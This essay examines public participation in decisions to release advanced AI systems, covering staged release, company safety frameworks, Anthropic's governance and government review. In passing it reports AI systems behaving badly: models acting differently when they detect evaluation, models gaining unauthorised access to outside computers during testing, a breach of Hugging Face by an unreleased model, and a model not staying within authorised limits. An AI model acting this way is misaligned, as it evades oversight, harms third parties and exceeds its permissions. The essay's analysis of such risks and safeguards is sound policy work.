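# Public participation in decisions to release advanced AI systems

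## Staged release and the ways a public can take part in it

Developers of advanced AI systems often use staged release, in which they first give a new system to a small group, or give everyone a weaker or more restricted version, and check for problems before each further step. Whoever controls these checks has considerable power, because a wrong decision can put a dangerous tool within reach of people who will misuse it or keep a useful one from people who need it. Many of the people affected have never dealt with the developer. This raises the questions of what part the public should have in the decision, and whether a company's own review can stand in for public consent when the company wants to move faster than it said it would.

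### What a release decision consists of

A developer releasing an AI system has to make at least four decisions: who gets access, which functions they can use, which safeguards apply, and whether anyone can undo the release.

Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, academics, civil society groups and media organisations, lists the main types of access in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. In closed development, only staff and a few outside testers use the model. With hosted access, people use it over the internet while it stays on machines the developer controls. With open access, the developer publishes the weights, the numbers produced by training, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes arrangements in between, such as a download that leaves out some components.

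The functions and safeguards in a release matter as much as the number of people who have access. Two customers may both have "access to the model" when only one can fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), or when a filter stops one of them from getting help with software exploits.

Whether a release can be undone depends mostly on where the weights are. A company that hosts a model can switch it off, as Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, did with Fable 5 when the US government ordered it to. Partnership on AI notes that once weights are public, the original developer in effect cannot shut down the systems that others build with them. Weights can also leak before a developer decides to release them publicly. Meta restricted its LLaMA model to academics and other approved applicants in 2023, but Seger and colleagues report that the weights were on a file-sharing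 network a week later. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, and Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, reports that the weights leaked 12 days later.

Public objections can still lead to changes after a hosted release, but they have little effect once a model's weights are published, so participation in that decision is mainly useful beforehand. Even a hosted release is only partly reversible, because changing or withdrawing the model does not erase knowledge of software flaws that people have already found with its help.

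### From GPT-2 to hosted models

Accounts of staged release usually start with GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI had trained four versions with different numbers of parameters, a rough measure of a model's size. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that the company published the smallest, with 124 million parameters, in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI held back the larger versions because larger models tended to produce more coherent text, and it feared they would be used for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. The intervals gave it time to study a smaller model before deciding whether to release a larger one.

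During those months OpenAI's staff monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 but little sign that these people could carry it out, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. They admitted that such monitoring could easily miss a state-sponsored group. Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin partnered with OpenAI to study misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text. The Cornell group reported that each increase in model size added less to how hard the text was for people to detect.

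OpenAI also talked with companies that disinformation campaigns might target and with activists who work on online abuse. This was consultation in the strict sense, because OpenAI asked for their views but kept the decision. Solaiman and colleagues describe a different role for the general public, writing that OpenAI hoped a slow release would let ordinary readers get used to treating any text with slightly more suspicion.

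Other groups don't have to follow a developer's release schedule, as became clear early on with GPT-2. A student at the Technical University of Munich replicated the model and, after talking with researchers, decided not to publish it. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that replication was feasible. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy could no longer work as a release strategy, because motivated people would reproduce the result anyway.

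The term took on a looser meaning once leading developers began selling hosted access. According to the forum post *Staged release*, it may now mean releasing a weaker version first, starting with few users, or starting with some functions switched off. The post's author doubts that any of these matters much while each new model is only slightly better than what is already available, but expects staging to matter more once a modest advance could enable catastrophic misuse.

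In a staged release, someone other than the developer could choose who gets access first. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to pick the individuals and organisations with early access. One reason was that auditors who depend on the developer for access may withhold unflattering findings for fear of losing it. Five years later, Anthropic was still choosing its own early partners.

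### Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that by the company's account could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model, for defensive work, to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the programme's announcement, said that Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available but hoped to offer models of that class to everyone eventually, once it had safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs. The company planned to try new safeguards first on a less risky Claude Opus model.

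According to a footnote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the company's safety framework (the document in which a developer states the safeguards that particular capabilities or risks require before release) did not oblige it to hold the model back. The restriction was voluntary, and a company can lift a voluntary restriction by itself.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that general access would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Seven days later it released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and described its new safeguards as robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that in less than three months the company had gone from treating no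 existing safeguard as sufficient to releasing a public version.

Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model, distinct from Mythos Preview. In Fable 5, classifiers (separate AI systems that screen for misuse) detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers these requests instead. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions. It released Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity safeguards, only to the Glasswing partners, and planned a version for selected biology researchers. Restricted access has continued to change, and on 6 October Anthropic introduced three tiers for security professionals who apply.

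This sequence illustrates four terms used in the rest of the argument. A *release schedule* is the set of stages a developer has announced or agreed to, with the conditions for moving from one to the next. Anthropic's schedule began with access for selected partners, followed by a trial of new safeguards on an Opus model and then general access to a Mythos-class model. The *stage condition* for the last step was safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse reliably. An *override* is a decision to depart from the schedule by skipping or shortening a stage or waiving its conditions. It would have been an override if Anthropic had opened Fable 5 to everyone without the classifiers because a competitor was about to launch. A *delay* is a decision to slow down. In a brief test, Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting around the safeguards.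 It would have been a delay if Anthropic had postponed the launch to investigate.

Anthropic said it had met its condition, citing a bug bounty in which outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. But the condition had no numerical threshold. On 2 June the company had said that safeguards "both strong and precise enough" were a major challenge, and it admitted that the ones it released a week later were imprecise. They sometimes stop harmless requests, and they divert most questions about biology and chemistry. A fair reading is that Anthropic accepted less precision in exchange for strength, and so released the model sooner than its earlier statement suggested. A less charitable reading is that it changed its standard. Outsiders cannot tell which from the announcements, because Anthropic set no threshold beforehand, and they can only detect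 an override if the original schedule was precise. The June plan gave calendar dates only for matters of computing capacity. Subscribers would have Fable 5 at no extra cost through 22 June and pay by usage from the 23rd.

Anthropic said it had worked with its partners, the security industry, maintainers of open-source software and the US government before the June expansion. Of these, only the government has much claim to represent the public.

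### How much power participation carries

The best-known yardstick for public participation is "A Ladder of Citizen Participation", published in 1969 by Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in its urban programmes. It ranks participation on eight rungs by how much power citizens gain. Arnstein counted the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, as no participation at all, because officials use them to win people over or cure them of their objections. She grouped the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism. In placation, a few citizens get seats on a committee, but officials keep the right to judge their advice. Citizens have power over the outcome only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

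*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) applies a scale of this kind to AI, inspired in part by Arnstein and by the autonomy levels of self-driving cars. Its six Democracy Levels, L0 to L5, measure how many of five roles a "unilateral authority", usually the company in a release decision, has handed to a democratic process: informing the decision, specifying it, making it binding, starting the process, and governing how the arrangement works. The paper defines a democratic process as collective decision-making with a kind of equality among the participants at an essential stage. Most of its examples involve a representative group chosen by lottery.

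Most proposals for public participation in release decisions take one of five forms, which the table lists from least to most power for the public. The examples concern the step from access for selected partners to general access, and all except the system card are hypothetical. The forms correspond only approximately to the rungs of Arnstein's ladder.

| Form | What it requires | Arnstein's rung | Democracy Level | Example |
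|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being informed | The developer publishes its decision and its reasons | Informing | L0 | Anthropic publishes a system card |
| Consultation | The developer asks for views and stays free to interpret or ignore them | Consultation, placation | L1 | A public panel comments on the safeguards, then Anthropic decides |
| Shared decision | The public body's decision takes effect unless the developer amends or rejects it by a process or criteria fixed beforehand | Partnership | L2 | The panel writes the stage condition, and Anthropic may refuse it only on grounds it published in advance |
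| Delegated decision | The public body's decision binds the developer, within its mandate and if feasible | Delegated power | L3, or L4 if a set condition starts the process | The panel rules on whether the safeguards meet the condition |
| Veto | No release goes ahead without the public body's agreement | A form of delegated power | No level of its own; needs L3 to bind and L4 to be dependable | General access waits until the panel agrees |

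On Arnstein's ladder, "informing" means that officials inform citizens, but at L1 it means that citizens inform the authority. A company that publishes a system card of more than 200 pages has informed the public in Arnstein's sense but is still at L0.

Moving from L1 to L2 requires more of both the public and the company. At L1 the public's output can take any form, since company staff will interpret it. At L2 a panel has to produce something that staff could carry out as written, and the company has to state in advance the process it would follow to refuse. Ovadya and colleagues illustrate this with Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project in which Anthropic had a roughly representative group of Americans propose and rate principles for an AI system. They say it was arguably a step from L0 to L1. The same exercise could have counted as L2 if Anthropic had fixed beforehand how it would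 edit, accept or reject the principles.

L3 takes away the company's power to refuse, but the company still decides whether to convene anyone. This matters a great deal for overrides, because a company in a hurry can choose not to ask. L4 removes that choice by tying the process to a trigger fixed in advance, such as a plan to deploy a new model. A proposal to override the release schedule could be another trigger. At L5, control of the rules passes to a system of checks and balances, which decides when and how to use democratic processes.

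Public participation can be institutionalised, meaning that a rule stops the decider from dropping it when it is inconvenient, and still give people little power. A statutory right to comment, for example, would only let people be consulted, but it would apply to every release. A one-off binding vote would give them more power, though it might never be repeated.

The veto's place at the top of the table is open to dispute, because its holders can stop a release but cannot set its terms, and Arnstein treated a citizen veto as one variety of delegated power. It comes last here because it is the only form meant solely to stop a developer that wants to go ahead. The veto at L2 is different because it belongs to the company.

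A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that an organisation that moves up a level with a poor process may bind itself to a poorly made decision. Before a move, they would ask whether participants are representative, informed and protected against manipulation, whether the company can legally and technically bind itself, and whether the wider public knows of the process and accepts it. A body can have a high level of power without doing well on these other measures. They place Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on individual posts, at L4 for those rulings, but note that it was never designed to be democratically representative.

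They also leave open which decisions ought to go to the public. They think the moral case is stronger when a decision burdens or benefits third parties, those people cannot reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the expense. They name the safety thresholds for releasing more capable models as a plausible candidate. Mythos-class models seem to fit, since Anthropic estimated that for most of its Glasswing partners, a major attack on the partner's code could affect more than 100 million people, whether or not those people had ever used Claude.

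### Three meanings of "democratising AI"

When AI companies talk about democracy, they often mean wider access. Microsoft wrote of taking AI out of the ivory towers and making it accessible to all. Stability AI presented Stable Diffusion as a tool for billions of people. Researchers often do the same. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined papers on language processing and machine learning with democratisation as an explicit theme. It found that 75% gave no goal for democratisation, and it identified wider access and use as the main goals. Anthropic also described wider access, but without the language of democracy, when it called the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a step towards bringing advanced AI "to as many users as possible".

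Seger and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "democratising AI", which concern its use, development, profits and governance. Use and development are both largely matters of access. They define democratising governance as spreading influence over decisions about AI to a wider community. This can include public input on how a model behaves, as in Collective Constitutional AI, and public power over whether a developer releases the model. A person can help write a chatbot's principles without having any say in when it is released.

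Giving the public power over release can conflict with widening access. The public might choose to keep a system restricted, as legislatures do with certain medicines, and Seger and colleagues argue that the democratic decision should then take precedence over wider access. Many people can still benefit from a restricted system. They give the example of an AI tool for drug discovery that could also help someone design a chemical weapon. Use of the tool could be limited to a small number of licensed researchers, while everybody gets the medicines.

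People hold five competing views on how much power the public should have over whether, when and on what terms an AI system is released, and on what it would take for the result to count as consent. Some hold that the developer should decide through its own review, because it knows the system best and can act quickly. Others would give the decision to government, which answers to voters and can force a company to comply. Supporters of company-run consultation want the developer to hear public opinion before it decides, but to keep the decision. Advocates of citizens' assemblies would have a group chosen by lottery to reflect the population hear the evidence, deliberate, and then recommend or decide. Still others want enforceable legal rights for people to comment before a release, object to it, and report what goes wrong.

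## The case for letting the developer's own review decide

Company review is the internal process a developer uses to judge whether to release a system, including the committees and outside testers it chooses. OpenAI and Anthropic both use it, under safety frameworks they wrote. Defenders argue that release is a technical decision, that someone often has to make it quickly and on evidence that is risky to share, and that the developer is best placed to do so. This argument doesn't require companies to be wiser or more public-spirited than anyone else.

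### Why the developer might be the best judge

Only the developer can examine the model without its filters, the copies saved during training, and the records of how its own staff use it. This access matters more as models get harder to test. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) describes a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that Claude may change its behaviour when it detects or infers that it is being evaluated. Outside testers with a few days' access may then be misled, while Anthropic's staff can look for the cause of the change in the training data and the model's internal workings.

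Company review is also fast. In August 2026 OpenAI's staff spent a few days evaluating Astra, then an unreleased model, and concluded one night that they could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Nobody could recruit and brief a citizens' panel in that time. But speed is a better argument for letting a company stop than for letting it go ahead. A developer that finds a dangerous ability may have only hours to contain it, while a launch can usually wait a few weeks. The exception is when the model is itself a defence, as Mythos Preview was for the organisations using it to find flaws before attackers did.

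Some of the evidence is dangerous to publish. A full account of how testers got past a filter on biological weapons would help anyone who wanted to do the same. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company can black out such details in the reports it publishes, along with trade secrets, personal information and anything the law forbids it to disclose. In July 2026 it also narrowed access to the complete reports inside the company, from all staff with regular clearance to a group of at least 200 employees. This restriction supports the argument for secrecy, but it also shows that a group larger than most citizens' assemblies can know the details. Members of an assembly would need the vetting and the duty of confidentiality that employees already have.

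A developer whose model causes serious harm can lose customers and face lawsuits. Anthropic has also answered to public shareholders since it listed on the stock market in November 2026, and The Korea Times article argues that listings could strengthen the incentive to prevent failures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a further incentive, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

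These incentives have limits. A company can lose no more than it is worth, while an attack carried out with its model could do far greater harm to people who never bought anything from it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, fears that Anthropic's stock market listing will increase the pressure on the company to stay ahead of its competitors, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*.

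Finally, developers learn from releasing gradually, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, and can revise their tests as they learn. In 2024 Anthropic stopped tying its thresholds to tests specified in advance, saying that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. A legislature or a public panel would find it even harder to keep up. Feedback from outsiders also helps. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which the company compared with the bug bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. Anthropic set this goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself, counting the goal as complete on 6 October, almost three months early.

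### How the two companies review a model

Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tests models for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, then compares the results with two thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open up new routes. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, since it can do damage before release.

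A group of OpenAI's own leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the safeguards. It can recommend approving the release, testing further or strengthening the safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. OpenAI has also committed to publishing its findings for each major model.

The company also chooses which harms to include. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Disinformation was one of the main reasons the company had given for holding back GPT-2. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the change, but people outside the company had no vote on it.

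Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, dated 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. One covers AI that helps people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and another covers AI that gives well-resourced teams the scarce expertise needed to make new ones. A third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage, and the last covers the automation of research. The framework has no threshold for cyberattacks, which helps explain why Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview was voluntary. OpenAI has one, so the same cyber ability can trigger a rule at OpenAI but not at Anthropic.

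The research threshold shows how much judgement these rules involve. Anthropic considers it met if AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means fitting two years' progress into one. If developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, they make a ninefold gain, and two such gains in one year would multiply to 81-fold. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

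Anthropic's experts set out their evidence in a *Risk Report*, which also explains whether the benefits to the world justify the risks. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead, and normally inform the board afterwards. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each release, but it has promised a separate analysis whenever it releases a significantly more capable model.

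So executives at both companies can approve an ordinary release without the board's agreement, and they also run the business that profits from it.

### When a rival moves first

An override is most tempting when a competitor has already released a comparable system, and both frameworks address this case. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical system without similar protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

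This makes some sense. If an equally capable model is available without safeguards, someone planning an attack will use that one, and OpenAI's restrictions will mostly inconvenience its own customers. The conditions also prevent OpenAI from quietly matching a careless competitor. But OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and its safeguards could fall to just above those of the least careful developer. The public would hear about the decision but have no right to object.

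Anthropic made a bigger change on 24 February 2026, when it removed its pledge to pause, a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* had allowed exceptions to this pledge. Anthropic could rely on interim measures if it was unable to put the required safeguards in place immediately. A footnote added that it might lower the required safeguards if another leading developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent protection.

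Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to reinforce what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent. It now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, of which it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations:

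- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors at this level have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good.

Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to release is greatest. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but any company has that freedom, and the statement gives outsiders no commitment to hold Anthropic to.

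Anthropic justified the change by arguing that a developer that pauses alone could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen". If rivals would carry on regardless, Anthropic would lose influence by pausing and protect few people. But if developers copy one another's safety practices, as Amodei's Race to the Top assumes, Anthropic made it easier for others to abandon their pledges by dropping its own.

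The February rewrite also shows how a company can depart from a safety commitment without an override, by changing the conditions and then meeting the new ones. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors. The company doesn't have to publish the new text before the day it takes effect, so the public may have no chance to comment.

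The policy does include an extra check for cases where Anthropic wants to go ahead mainly because rival systems already pose similar risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer cannot approve the Risk Report by themselves in these cases, and both the board and the Trust must explicitly agree.

These provisions became more pressing in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a filing on 10 November that it had met the research threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, the company had said, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, but outsiders can't easily tell which promises now apply. For example, the first promise to delay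 covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too.

### Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is Anthropic's main answer to the objection that its executives are judges in their own case. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors, and Anthropic kept this arrangement when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026. The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and would have to act through the directors they elect.

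Public investors have little control over Anthropic. Its seven co-founders have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Business partners also own shares. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, bought about $1 billion of its stock, and Google bought about $10 billion. Anthropic created a class of shares without general voting rights mainly for such partners, though a supplier or lender can have influence without a vote.

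This structure should reassure anyone who worries that shareholders will push for early releases, but it does less for someone who wants release decisions to be accountable to the public. Trustees bring expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy, but they elect their own successors, and the public has no vote. The newest trustee is Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, whose appointment Kahn (2026) reported in October in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the trust agreement is not public.

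The Trust also has to fill its seats to have a majority on the board. In early October, before the listing, one of its four places on the seven-member board was vacant. According to loops, this left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie. Anthropic has since set up a board committee on safety and risk. At the time of the October filing, its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. The Trust had elected both.

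### What companies have done with this power

OpenAI's handling of Astra is a good recent test of company review. After the warning of 7 August, the company tightened the controls on its research systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Astra was only part of the reason, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by another unreleased OpenAI system.

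OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company restarted the training run on 28 August and classed Astra as Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September. On 3 September it began releasing the model, as GPT-6 Astra, to a limited set of organisations. It planned to release a version that refuses advanced cybersecurity requests to paying ChatGPT users within days.

On a favourable reading, the framework worked. OpenAI found a danger before release, disclosed it at once, accepted a costly pause and then released a restricted version. But less than four weeks passed between the warning and the release, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was already rewriting the framework. The same company identified the danger, chose the remedy and judged it good enough, while revising the rules it was supposed to apply.

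The decision on Astra's successor is better evidence for company review. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In late September, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. The company's own tests therefore led to a delay with an obvious commercial cost. The decision does not show what OpenAI would have done if a competitor had already released an equivalent model.

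Reviewing a model before release also does not protect people from harm during testing. Hugging Face was the victim of a model that OpenAI had not released. According to The Korea Times, Anthropic has reported four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during evaluations by an outside partner. Better safeguards during development could prevent such incidents, which happen before a pre-launch review takes place.

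In an older case, Microsoft reportedly skipped the review altogether. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board to review new models before release. In 2024 Kevin Roose of the New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but later acknowledged that it had used an early version. The public heard about it more than a year later, and only because a former employee spoke up.

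Anthropic's policy now makes it easier for staff to report a similar breach. They can do so anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

### Outside checks that companies have accepted

Anthropic chooses the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, but the Trust has to approve the choice and can ask for a review itself. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their criticisms as long as they don't reveal confidential information. The timing limits their influence, because they receive a report only around the time the board does and have 30 days to comment. The chief executive may already have approved the release by then. Anthropic says it will try to have the reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider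 a report.

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei proposed in September 2026 that the whole industry adopt them, and Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for others. The Korea Times reports that six researchers now have this access to Anthropic's internal systems and safety practices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment.

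Such evaluators can learn much more than a tester who sees only the finished model. But access does not give them power to stop a release, and their independence depends on who appoints and can dismiss them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which predates the arrangement, has no rules on either point. Anthropic made the commitment voluntarily and could presumably withdraw it. In his November essay, Amodei proposed making embedded evaluators part of future legislation.

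Funding can also affect assessors' independence. Anthropic plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years in a partnership with the consultancy Accenture to expand independent assessment of AI, and Accenture will contribute another $1 billion. The field probably needs the money, but assessors may hesitate to criticise a company that finances so much of their work. Anthropic recognises this problem in its own policy, under which Risk Report reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success.

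On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The Accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company could drop its auditor if an audit became inconvenient.

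The Korea Times article proposes a stricter arrangement based on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under that law, managers of American public companies must assess their controls over financial reporting, and many of these companies must have an independent auditor verify the assessment. A similar law for AI could require audits of the most important safety controls.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning an industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American brokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported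 that the companies hoped to launch their body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, "without government oversight".

Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and can overturn its decisions. Without a public regulator behind it, the AI body could not make a developer join or stay. Its founders could also choose the people who judge them, and nobody outside the industry could remove a checker who was too lenient.

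The companies can reply that they wanted public oversight and did not get it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that they first sought a federal role and only later turned to a body of their own. Anthropic had already argued in its July policy that third parties should ultimately decide whether each developer's case for safety is adequate, and that national regulation was one way to arrange this. In the meantime, it suggested, independent bodies could enforce high standards through voluntary agreements. Amodei's proposals for legislation also include compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits. This is a reasonable defence of the industry body as a stopgap, but companies that make it accept that developers should not permanently have the final say over their own safety.

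## The case for letting government decide on the public's behalf

If developers should not permanently have the final say over their own releases, an elected government is the obvious body to take over. Supporters of government review, in which a public authority tests or approves a system, think moving the decision from the developer to that authority solves the problem. They see no need for new ways for the public to take part, because voters have already chosen people to make decisions of this kind and can replace them at the next election.

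Governments also have powers that companies and citizens' panels lack. A government can make a developer hand over its test results, punish it for lying about them, and compare them with classified intelligence on who is trying to misuse AI. It can also pass a law that binds every developer, which largely removes, at least within one country, the worry about careless rivals that led Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause.

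Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, points out that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. Cars are the weakest precedent, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards and the regulator mostly acts afterwards, through tests and recalls. A government can therefore either approve products in advance or withdraw them later. For AI, the difference matters most when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall them after release.

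### Himmelreich's argument against more participation

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich defends a version of this view in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023). He opposes the demand that more people participate directly in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment.

Himmelreich has five objections to the demand for public participation. He argues that the demand rests on weak grounds because it doesn't answer a real need for legitimacy, and that participation is redundant where it overlaps with existing ways of governing. He also argues that participation takes a lot of resources, which leads to injustices of its own. In a release decision, for example, people who can spare a week to study a model's safety tests would probably have more influence than people who can't. He expects participants to overlook moral problems, and he doubts that participation is the right response to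 the injustices that lead people to call for it.

He still wants AI to be governed democratically, but he concludes that governments should make their administrative and executive work more democratic instead of broadening and deepening participation. For release decisions, that might mean an agency that publishes its criteria and must give reasons for its rulings, with a legislature that questions its director and courts that can overturn those rulings.

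The best reply starts by disputing that public participation is redundant. Participation duplicates the work of existing institutions only if those institutions govern the decision. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, no federal law required anyone in government to decide whether to allow the release.

Elections also give voters little control over individual releases. People vote every few years, on taxes, immigration and everything else at once, while leading developers release new models every few months. Himmelreich could answer that legislatures and agencies exist to fill in the details. But officials then make choices that voters never considered, and one common way to hold them accountable is to require them to publish draft rules and respond to public comments, which is also a form of participation, within government agencies. So the two sides are closer than the paper's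 title suggests, and much of their disagreement is about where the public should take part.

Himmelreich's alternative depends on officials using their power in a way that legislatures, courts and voters can check. The United States tested this condition in the summer of 2026.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Political infighting over how restrictive and mandatory the testing of new models should be had delayed the order for weeks, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*.

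The order, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". In the same period, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

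- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days therefore come before the first outside organisations get the model, which may be long before the public gets it. In a staged release like that of Mythos Preview, the government would see the model before the Glasswing partners did, and the order requires no further review before general access.

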